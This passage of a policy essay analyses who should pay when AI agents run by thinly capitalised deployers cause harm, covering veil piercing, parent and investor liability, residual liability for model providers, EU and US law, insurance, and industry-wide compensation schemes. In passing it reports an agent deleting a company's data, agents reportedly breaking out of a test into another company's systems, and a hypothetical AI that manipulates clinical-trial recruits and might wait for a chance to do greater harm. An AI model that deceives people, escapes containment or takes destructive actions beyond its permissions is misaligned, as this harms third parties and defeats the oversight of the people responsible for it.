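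Courts already ignore the corporate form in some cases, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. They are most willing to do so when owners have mixed the company's money with their own or used the company to deceive people. Too little capital usually counts against the owners but is seldom enough by itself, as in the New York taxi case. California's highest court was stricter with owners in *Minton v. Cavaney* (1961), which followed a girl's drowning at a public swimming pool. The court reasoned that people who actively run a company can be personally liable if its capital is trifling compared with its risks.

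Robert Thompson's 1991 study of about 1,600 American cases found that courts pierced the corporate veil in roughly 40% of them. They did so in about 31% of tort cases and 42% of contract cases. Hansmann and Kraakman's argument would recommend the reverse, though the tort and contract cases may have differed in strength. Thompson found no case in which a court held shareholders of a publicly traded company liable. An owner who keeps proper accounts and deceives no one can therefore run AI agents through a nearly empty company with a fair chance of protecting personal savings.

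### Parent companies after *Bestfoods*

The case for limited liability is weakest when the shareholder is another company. A parent that owns all of a subsidiary doesn't need protection from fellow shareholders' debts, and it can usually find out what the subsidiary is doing and change it.

In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court narrowed parent companies' liability under Superfund. Some appeals courts had held parents liable for a subsidiary's cleanup costs if they controlled the subsidiary or could have done so. The Supreme Court held that a parent is liable only if it operated the polluting site itself or a court pierces the corporate veil.

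*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) studied what subsidiaries did next. Parents gained protection only in regions where courts had previously applied the broader tests, because the other regions already had a narrow one. The study covered 6,953 parent companies, with an average of 2.8 subsidiary plants each. It compared plants in the affected regions with plants elsewhere that had the same parent, and with others that used the same chemicals.

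Over the next five years, the affected plants put 5% to 9% more toxic material into the ground than the comparison plants. They also cut back pollution control in their production processes, such as modified equipment, by 15% to 17%. Akey and Appel found no measurable change in output or employment, so higher production doesn't explain the extra pollution. The change was concentrated in subsidiaries closer to insolvency. This matches the theory, because a parent's protection from liability matters only when the subsidiary can't pay.

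The market value of parent companies with a lot at stake rose by about 1% around the oral arguments in the case, which suggests that investors expected the protection to be worth something. Pollution also rose more where executives' pay rewarded them for taking risks. The overall effect was modest, though. Most subsidiaries can pay their own debts, and other environmental laws still applied to all of them.

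The Strategic Management Society's *New Study Suggests Major Chemical Corporations Hide Most Polluting Activities in Subsidiaries* reports a larger estimate, with each added layer of subsidiaries associated with 39% more toxic emissions. This is weaker evidence that the layers caused the pollution, because companies with dirtier operations may have had more reason to add layers.

For AI, the *Bestfoods* approach would protect a parent from liability if it left all decisions about agents to a poorly funded subsidiary, but not if its own engineers set the agents' permissions. If ownership alone made a parent liable for whatever its wholly owned subsidiary couldn't pay, the parent would gain nothing by neglecting to learn what the subsidiary's agents were doing. It could still avoid liability by selling the subsidiary, as oil companies sell old wells, or by hiring an independent agency, so the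 rule would work best if businesses were also liable for the deployers they hire.

### Venture investors in AI start-ups

Many AI start-ups have no large bank loan and get their money from venture funds, which buy shares in them. Lender liability would not affect these deployers unless it also covered shareholders.

A venture fund can often see and control more than a bank can. It usually invests in stages, and may have a board seat and a veto over some major decisions. Before each payment, it could ask for test results, a list of the systems the agents can change, and proof that someone has successfully restored a backup. Between payments, the fund's director could ask for reports of small failures. But a partner who sits on several boards won't read agents' logs, and may know little about the customers' systems, where much of the damage would happen.

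Funds also currently have little reason to monitor their companies closely. A fund expects many of its companies to fail, and an accident that costs the victims $10 million costs the fund no more than an ordinary failure would. Allowing funds to monitor isn't enough to change that. The 1996 law left lenders completely free to inspect polluters, and pollution still rose once the lenders had less to lose.

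Suppose a fund pays $2 million for 20% of the start-up in the earlier comparison of deployers. The start-up has $1.5 million available for victims and could cause $10 million in harm. Under Hansmann and Kraakman's proportional rule, the fund would owe $1.7 million of the $8.5 million shortfall. If the chance of such an accident were 1% a year, this liability would cost the fund an average of $17,000 a year, which is less than 1% of its investment and unlikely to stop it from investing.

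The founders would owe the other $6.8 million. If creditors could reach only $300,000 of the founders' assets, victims would still collect only $3.5 million in total. Proportional liability works poorly when most of the shares belong to people without much money. Making the fund pay whatever the founders couldn't would fill the gap, but its expected cost would rise to $82,000 a year, and an investor with a small stake could face a bill several times larger than its investment. The fund would also demand more shares in return, which would leave the founders with less to lose and create another form of Pitchford's problem.

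Funds can be judgment-proof too. Once a fund has invested its money, it mostly owns shares in other start-ups, which it may be unable to sell quickly. Its backers ordinarily risk only the money they promised to put in. If the law made funds liable, their managers could set up a separate fund for each dangerous company.

Shipping companies have limited their liability by dividing their fleets among separate companies. Van 't Veld and colleagues report that single-ship companies owned 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991. Some of that increase may have had other causes, but when Congress was about to remove most limits on liability for oil spills in 1990, shippers were openly preparing to split up their fleets. One Texas trader offered to take ownership of refiners' oil while it was at sea, and so bear the risk, for at least 10 cents a barrel.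 A similar business could hold shares in AI start-ups on behalf of investors who wanted the profits without the liability.

The effect on new companies would depend on how well investors could judge each company's risk. Society would benefit if they refused to fund a start-up whose agents cost society more than they earn. But investors who couldn't judge the danger might avoid every company whose agents handle payments or medical records, as some banks avoided dry cleaners. Careful founders without personal wealth would then suffer most, and large companies that finance AI projects from their own profits would face less competition.

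A narrower rule could limit this damage. The law could require start-ups that deploy risky agents to carry a set amount of insurance, and make major shareholders liable up to that amount only if the company had let its cover lapse. Investors can check an insurance certificate without understanding the model, and they would know before investing the most they could owe. The rule would help enforce the insurance requirement but would not cover harm above the required amount.

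None of these rules would reach a deployer with no outside finance. A freelancer or a two-person agency can start running AI agents with a laptop and a few subscriptions, so it needs no bank loan or venture funding. It does depend on a model provider, however, unless it uses an open-weight model.

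## Making model providers liable

A model provider usually has much more money than a small deployer and can change how the model behaves. It also serves many deployers, so making it liable could influence thousands of small businesses that victims gain little by suing.

### When users should pay alone

In *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, Hay and Spier (2005) asked when a manufacturer should pay for harm that its customer does to someone else, such as when a lawnmower flings a stone into a neighbor's eye or a gun owner shoots somebody.

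They found that customers who can pay for all the harm they cause should bear the liability alone. Such customers use the product carefully and buy it only when it is worth its full cost, including the cost of accidents. These customers will also pay extra for a safer version, so manufacturers have a reason to supply one even if they can't be sued. By this reasoning, a bank should pay when its AI agent corrupts a stranger's records, and the model provider should owe nothing.

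Hay and Spier assume that customers can judge a product's safety before they buy it, but a bank choosing an AI model can't pay extra to avoid a fault it doesn't know about. Hidden faults are therefore a reason to hold providers liable even when deployers can pay damages. Hay and Spier also assume perfect competition, but most AI agents run on models from three families.

Customers who can't pay for the harm they cause want a cheap product, place little value on features that mainly protect strangers, and buy too much. In Hay and Spier's basic model, the best strict-liability rule for such customers is residual liability, under which the customer pays up to everything it owns and the manufacturer pays the rest. The customer still takes too little care, because it has no more to lose than before. But the manufacturer now has the right incentive to make the product safer, and the price rises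 to include the harm that customers can't pay for.

Suppose 1,000 deployers like the firm in the worked example, each with $200,000 and basic safeguards, run agents on the same model. The provider could spend $5 million on better training, which would cut the deployers' accident rate from 1% to 0.5% a year and prevent $25 million in expected harm. Without residual liability, the training would save each deployer only $1,000, so the provider could recover at most $1 million through higher prices. With residual liability, the training would also cut the provider's own expected damages by $24 million, so the provider would pay for it.

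### Full, shared and residual liability

The table shows who would pay for the firm's $5 million accident under different rules.

| Rule | Firm pays | Provider pays | Victims' unpaid loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer liable alone | $200,000 | $0 | $4.8 million |
| Provider fully liable | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| Liability shared equally | $200,000 | $2.5 million | $2.3 million |
| Provider liable for the residual | $200,000 | $4.8 million | $0 |

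Full provider liability compensates the victims but removes the firm's remaining reason to be careful. The firm would drop its basic safeguards to save $1,000 unless the provider insisted on them.

Under shared liability, a court divides the damages according to each party's responsibility. The table assumes that each party owes only its own half, and the firm can't pay most of its half. In some American states and types of case, victims can instead collect the whole sum from any one defendant. Shared liability then works much like residual liability, but only if the provider was partly responsible. Under Hay and Spier's version of residual liability, the provider owes the $4.8 million that the firm can't pay, even if the provider did nothing wrong.

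### What the provider would charge

If the provider could see the firm's safeguards, it would be in the same position as a retailer that was vicariously liable for the firm. It would expect to pay $48,000 a year if the firm had basic safeguards and $9,600 if the firm had full ones. If the provider added the relevant amount to the subscription price, the firm would choose full safeguards. The provider could also refuse to serve deployers that lacked them. Unlike the retailer, it could build one system of checks and use it for every customer.

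If the provider couldn't see firms' safeguards, it would have the same problem as an insurer that couldn't. If every firm in the market were like this one, the provider would charge each $48,000, and the only effect would be less activity.

A uniform charge also makes careful deployers pay for careless ones. Suppose nine in ten deployers can pay for any accident and use full safeguards, while the rest resemble the firm. The average charge would be $4,800. A solvent deployer's total cost would rise from $30,000 to $34,800, so it would switch off a worthwhile agent that earned $32,000. The firm's total cost would be only $7,800, so it would keep running an agent that earned $25,000 and cost society $51,000.

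Hay and Spier give an example in which residual liability drives harmless customers out of the market. A product costs $10 to make. Harmless customers, who make up 99% of the market, value it at $12.99. The other 1% value it at $310.01, but each causes $300 of harm and can't pay for any of it. It is efficient for everyone to buy the product, and at a price of $10 everyone does. Residual liability adds the average harm of $3 to the price, and at $13 the harmless customers leave. The price then rises to $310, and only the harmful customers remain. But when harmful customers are more sensitive to price than harmless ones, residual liability works better than making only customers liable.

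The AI market could have the same problem. A bakery that uses an agent to write menus might cancel over a small surcharge, while a start-up whose whole business is an AI payment agent would stay. But the provider could apply the surcharge only to agents with access to bank accounts, which the menu agent doesn't need.

The provider could also ask deployers for proof of insurance. A deployer with $5 million of cover would leave no shortfall, so the provider could drop its surcharge. Residual liability might therefore spread insurance among small deployers without a government agency having to find them. Hay and Spier note that compulsory insurance alone gives manufacturers too little reason to make products safer. Residual liability would keep that incentive strongest where deployers remained uninsured.

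### What a provider can see and control

Hay and Spier assume that manufacturers can't control how customers use a product after buying it. This is true of lawnmowers but only partly true of AI models. When a deployer uses a model on the provider's servers, the provider handles every request and can record the commands that the model proposes. The provider can also check customers' identities, restrict what new customers do and suspend accounts that break its rules. It can set safe defaults, such as having an agent ask a person before deleting files or sending money.

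The provider sees much less of what happens elsewhere. It usually can't tell whether a deployer's backups work, whether employees read what they approve, or how much access a password gives. In the PocketOS incident, a monitoring system might have detected the deletion command, but the provider probably couldn't have known how much access the token gave. PocketOS also used the model through another company's coding tool, and in such cases the provider may not know who the deployer is.

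Cutting off a careless deployer helps only if it can't come back. Dangerous trucking companies have reopened under new names, and an AI deployer could do the same with a new email address and credit card. Liability would give providers a reason to check identities more thoroughly, but honest customers would then have to give up more privacy.

### Open-weight models

A developer loses most of these controls when it publishes its model's weights. It can still test the model first and train it to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often remove that training. It also cannot charge risky users more, because the download is usually free. Residual liability would leave the developer paying for harm with no customers to share the cost, so it would most likely stop publishing models. That would protect some strangers but deprive researchers and careful small businesses of a cheap tool they can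 inspect and modify.

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil thinks courts could plausibly hold a developer liable when someone does harm with its open-weight model, even a somewhat modified one. Weil sees no practical way to make the developer pay for the more indirect effects of publishing a strong model, which helps competitors catch up and may push other companies to release products carelessly.

The law is even less clear across borders. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American open-weight model. If the chatbot gives harmful advice, the local company's liability may be fairly clear, but the American developer's is unsettled. Victims may also struggle to collect from a developer with no assets in their country. Weil suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's judgments.

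Another option is to make the company that hosts the model liable. Many deployers rent access to open-weight models from cloud companies instead of buying their own hardware. The host didn't train the model, but it has a paying customer, can see some of what the model is used for and can stop the service. Host liability still wouldn't cover cases where a freelancer runs a model on a home computer.

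### Carelessness, prices and misuse

Residual liability wouldn't directly make the firm less careful, since the firm would still lose its $200,000 before the provider paid anything. But it could weaken pressure from others. A hospital that now requires its AI contractor to carry insurance might stop doing so if it knew the provider would cover any shortfall, and the provider would then have to require the insurance instead.

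The rule works partly by raising prices, which discourages uses that do more harm than good. Weil argues that liability would barely slow developers and their customers until the expected harm from AI approached its benefits.

This argument is weaker when many of the benefits go to people who aren't customers. For example, a medical discovery can help patients who never pay the model provider. If the provider pays for all the harm but receives only part of the benefit, it may be too cautious. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, cites these wider benefits as one argument for capping developers' liability.

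Misuse is harder to deal with. Suppose a criminal gets around a model's safeguards and uses the model to run a large scam. Weil thinks that under current American law the developer would probably escape liability if it had done the usual testing, even if its engineers knew the safeguards might fail. Weil would apply strict liability to foreseeable harm from the inherent dangers of the most advanced AI, as the law does to harm from blasting with dynamite.

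A provider can't take specific precautions against misuse that it couldn't foresee. Making it pay anyway would raise the price of a model that people often misuse, but honest customers would bear most of the increase. In 2005, Congress protected gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products. Weil distinguishes AI from guns because nobody can build a gun that works for home defense but not for murder, whereas AI developers can make at least some misuse harder.

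Supplier liability also has no obvious stopping point. Hay and Spier mention the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, in which the bomber used fertilizer, diesel fuel and a rented truck, and ask whether all three suppliers should have paid. A model provider is more closely connected to an accident when its agent chooses the harmful step itself, such as breaking into a system to finish a harmless task. A legislature could start with those cases and hold providers liable for deliberate misuse only if they were careless.

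### Product liability in Europe

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defects, even if the victim can't prove carelessness. The maker of a defective component can be liable too, which could include the provider of a model inside another company's product. When several companies are liable, a victim can claim the full amount from any of them, and the companies can't use a contract to limit what they owe the victim.

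These rules would help some victims of a software company with little money, but they leave large gaps. Only individuals can claim, so a supplier company whose order records vanished would get nothing. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, with exceptions for professional use. A business that uses an AI agent usually isn't a manufacturer, although it can become one by substantially modifying the product. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

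A manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product can agree by contract not to recover damages from that company. The manufacturer then bears the cost itself, which gives it a reason to check the software before using it. The agreement doesn't stop a victim from suing the small company.

If the liable companies are insolvent or no longer exist, the directive allows but doesn't require member states to use existing compensation schemes or create new ones, preferably funded without public money. A scheme that charged every software company the same fee would compensate victims without making anyone more careful.

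The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission withdrew in 2025, would have helped victims who had to prove fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. This might have helped victims win cases against solvent providers, though it wouldn't have helped insolvent deployers pay. Without the directive, a business that has lost its records depends mainly on national law.

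### Cases and bills in the United States

American courts have only begun to decide when AI developers are liable. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a court let the mother of a teenage user who had died by suicide pursue a product-liability claim against the chatbot's developer. Because the user was a customer and the developer ran the chatbot itself, the ruling gives little guidance on whether a provider is liable when another business harms a stranger using the provider's model.

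Proving that a provider was careless can also be difficult. Weil compares AI cases with car accident cases, where courts ask whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk. A court might similarly ask whether a developer ran the standard tests, not whether it should have released a model it didn't fully understand.

Several proposals in Congress would make developers easier to sue. One of them, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, would apply product-liability law to AI. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, the US attorney general, state attorneys general and private parties could sue developers over defective designs, missing warnings, broken warranties and unreasonably dangerous products. National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) reports that deployers could be liable for misuse or unauthorized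 changes, but could ask a court to dismiss them from a case if the developer was available and solvent.

That order is nearly the reverse of Hay and Spier's residual liability rule, under which the deployer pays first and the developer covers the shortfall. The AI LEAD Act would give victims of a deployer that cannot pay a solvent defendant if the AI system was defective. But it could also release a wealthy deployer that might have prevented the accident more cheaply than the developer.

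A Senate discussion draft from March 2026 would also create negligence, strict-liability and warranty claims against developers, and new liability for deployers. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* notes that the draft would override state AI rules, so its effect on victims would depend partly on which state protections they lost.

In the fall of 2026, lawmakers proposed making developers liable for AI agents that act without permission. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy proposed civil and criminal liability for both operators and developers of agents that hack (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). A draft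 by Representative Lori Trahan would go further by making developers pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Trahan's rule would help a small deployer's victims more, because they wouldn't have to show what the provider should have done differently.

### The Trump administration's support for liability

The Trump administration has opposed most new AI safety rules but supports holding developers liable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the government would not give AI companies a liability shield. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Bessent also held OpenAI's management responsible for an incident in which the company's agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. On October 9, a White House task force told AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm.

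Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. But Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, finds few precedents on who pays for damage by rogue agents or how careful developers must be. Weil told Bloomberg that under current law, an agent could do something that would be a crime for a person and nobody would be liable. Senator Hawley has called for new legislation, which puts him at odds with much of the Republican Party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

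The administration later softened its position on regulatory penalties. According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, the task force urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for AI companies that report critical incidents. More reporting could give insurers and courts more information about agents' failures. Limiting regulatory liability need not affect victims' lawsuits, but companies may hesitate to report an incident if victims can use the report against them.

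### Contracts that shift the risk

Besides capping what a deployer can recover from the provider, a provider's contract may require the deployer to cover the provider's losses if a third party sues. The Future of Life Institute says model developers use such terms to push liability onto small companies that can do little to test or fix the underlying model.

A contract between a provider and a deployer can determine which of them bears the cost, but it can't take away a stranger's right to sue the provider. If a court ordered the provider to pay the $4.8 million that the firm couldn't, the provider could demand the money back under the contract, but the firm would have no money left. If the deployer were a bank, the same contract would move the cost to a company that can pay, which is where Hay and Spier would usually put it.

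A legislature that adopted residual liability therefore wouldn't need to ban these terms altogether. It could require providers to pay victims before trying to recover anything from deployers. It might also stop providers from shifting the cost of hidden faults in the model to deployers, who can't correct faults they don't know about.

### Can model providers pay?

A large provider could cover the firm's $4.8 million shortfall. OpenAI's reported $300 million of insurance would be enough for 62 such shortfalls. But if one faulty model caused the same accident at 1,000 such firms, the combined shortfall would be $4.8 billion.

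*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* considers whether AI companies could pay $20 billion, its estimate of the most insurance that one company can buy. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could, since each had hundreds of billions of dollars in net assets in 2025. Smaller developers probably couldn't. Mistral's annual revenue was about $30 million at the time, and Cohere's was about $100 million. Most of their value lay in software and staff, which victims can't easily turn into cash.

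OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to classify. Both were losing money, but investors were willing to keep funding them. After a disaster, those investors might rescue the company or try to get out, so a high valuation doesn't guarantee that victims would be paid. Both companies have raised tens of billions of dollars since mid-2025 and could probably pay more now, although they also have very large computing bills. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement shows that it can absorb a large loss, but a $20 billion loss would be more than 13 times as large.

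Insurance might not help much with the worst accidents. Policies commonly exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. They also limit the total payment for claims arising from the same mistake. If a policy has a $5 million limit per claim and one data breach leads to 50 lawsuits, the insurer may owe only $5 million in total.

The study concludes that leading developers might take too little care more because of the race for market share than because of an inability to pay. By its account, the heads of OpenAI or xAI would probably not act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash. This is an intuition rather than a measurement, but it suggests that residual liability could affect providers in a fierce race less than Hay and Spier's model predicts.

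Providers with few assets could also undermine the rule. If solvent providers raised their prices to cover deployers' accidents, some deployers would switch to small providers that charged less because they couldn't pay damages. The riskiest deployers would save the most by switching. Requiring providers to carry a minimum amount of insurance would reduce this problem, and enforcing that requirement would be easier than finding every deployer.

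### Punitive damages for near misses

Some accidents could cost more than any company or insurer can pay. Weil therefore proposes charging developers for the risk of a catastrophe when their AI causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse.

Weil imagines an AI system that struggles to recruit people for a clinical trial, so it manipulates them into joining. Some suffer terrible side effects. Ordinary damages would compensate those patients. Weil would add punitive damages because the incident shows that the developer released a system willing to deceive people, and a more cunning system might have waited for a chance to do greater harm.

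How much harm this method can cover depends on how often near misses occur. If a developer can pay at most $20 billion each time and there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages could account for a catastrophe costing up to $20 trillion. With only 10 near misses, the limit would be $200 billion. Weil acknowledges that if near misses are rare, governments may have to require approval before AI systems are released.

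Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objects that this would be an unprecedented use of punitive damages and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Suitable near misses could be hard to identify, and courts' estimates of a catastrophe's probability would probably vary widely. Trout also suspects that developers facing such unpredictable penalties might gain more by hiring better lawyers than by improving safety.

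Near misses are also easy to hide. A deployer may be the only one to see an agent attempt something dangerous, and a developer that expects enormous damages has a strong reason to settle quietly. Weil's proposal would therefore work better if the law required companies to report incidents.

### Making AI companies cover each other

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes making the rest of the industry pay when one leading AI company causes a catastrophe and can't afford the damages. Each company's share would depend on a measure of its riskiness, calculated from factors such as its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. Friedman bases the proposal on the state funds through which American insurers cover the obligations of an insolvent competitor.

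Friedman expects companies to watch each other more closely if they might have to pay for each other's mistakes. They might agree on safety practices, hire outside auditors or share tools that make models safer. A company that develops such a tool now may struggle to profit from it because others can copy it. If companies were liable for each other's mistakes, sharing a tool that made a competitor less likely to cause a catastrophe would also reduce the company's own expected costs.

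A company could become less careful if it expected competitors to pay for its accidents. The simplest remedy is to make the company spend all its own money before competitors pay anything. Friedman worries that this could destroy a company close to an important safety breakthrough or let a less careful buyer acquire its technology. Competitors could instead start paying before the company runs out of money, perhaps through a loan that it would have to repay.

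Competitors may not be good monitors, however. They could lack access to each other's secret models, or use safety complaints to slow down a rival. Revenue and computing power are also poor measures of danger, since a large company can be careful. The industry's money is also limited. Friedman cites a $16 trillion estimate of the COVID-19 pandemic's cost to the United States, and an AI disaster on that scale would bankrupt most of the companies supposed to pay for it.

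The proposal would still need an ordinary liability rule for when the responsible company must pay. Without that rule, that company's competitors would have little to fear. The proposal also wouldn't cover the firm's $5 million accident, which is far below any plausible threshold for a catastrophe.

### The nuclear precedent

American nuclear power already combines private insurance with shared liability. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and its later amendments, the operator of a large reactor must carry about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute to a second layer, which brings total coverage to roughly $16 billion. Congress would decide how to deal with any further losses.

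In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout recommends a similar system for AI accidents that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Developers alone would be liable, regardless of fault and up to a cap, and they would have to buy insurance. Nuclear law generally directs claims toward the plant's operator rather than the reactor's designer, so Trout's proposal would move liability up the supply chain. Nuclear operators are few, large and licensed, and AI developers resemble them in that respect more than AI deployers do.

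Trout argues that exclusive liability keeps premiums down because several companies don't need to insure against the same accident. A cap also makes insurance affordable. Bankruptcy would limit what a developer pays even without a cap, so a cap well above the developer's assets can still put more money at stake. Trout doubts that raising the cap far above about $200 billion would make developers more careful. It would probably just lead them to do less.

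Compulsory insurance could also correct for overconfidence. The developers that race furthest ahead may be those that most underestimate the danger, and a premium turns a distant, uncertain loss into a bill they pay now. In nuclear power, the dominant liability insurer, American Nuclear Insurers, sends engineers to inspect plants. The industry also inspects itself through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute shared them with the utility's board and the nuclear regulator, which led to the chief executive's removal.

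Weil rejects a liability cap because it suits a system meant to compensate victims rather than prevent catastrophes. Weil also points out that engineers know how to make nuclear plants safe, whereas nobody has a reliable way to make advanced AI safe. Insurers' success with reactors may therefore be a poor guide to what they could achieve with AI models.

Exclusive liability would also remove deployers' liability for the worst accidents, even though deployers control backups, permissions and human oversight. Trout thinks deployers will be able to prevent fewer accidents as models become more autonomous. They may have less control over an agent's decisions, but they can still choose what the agent has access to.

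In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout proposes government insurance for losses that private insurers can't cover. Developers of models above a certain size would have to pay a fee for each training run, based on the risk of various disasters. The government would estimate that risk by surveying experts, including the developers. A scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum would reward answers that are more common than respondents predicted, which in theory makes honesty the best strategy if most other respondents are honest. The fees would help pay for safety research.

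The government's earlier fees for nuclear plants depended only on their maximum power, so operators couldn't lower them by running a plant more safely. Trout's fees might reward safety more directly, but nobody has tested the survey method on a problem like this, and developers would have a reason to understate the danger. To counter this, Trout would survey many independent experts and possibly leave out a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee.

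Tran questions whether governments should use public money to support private AI companies in this way, since AI doesn't always provide the clear public benefit that vaccines do. Charging a realistic fee would partly address that objection. But a fee set during training can't reflect what deployers later do with the model, so a deployer that gave an agent access to critical systems without backups would pay nothing extra.
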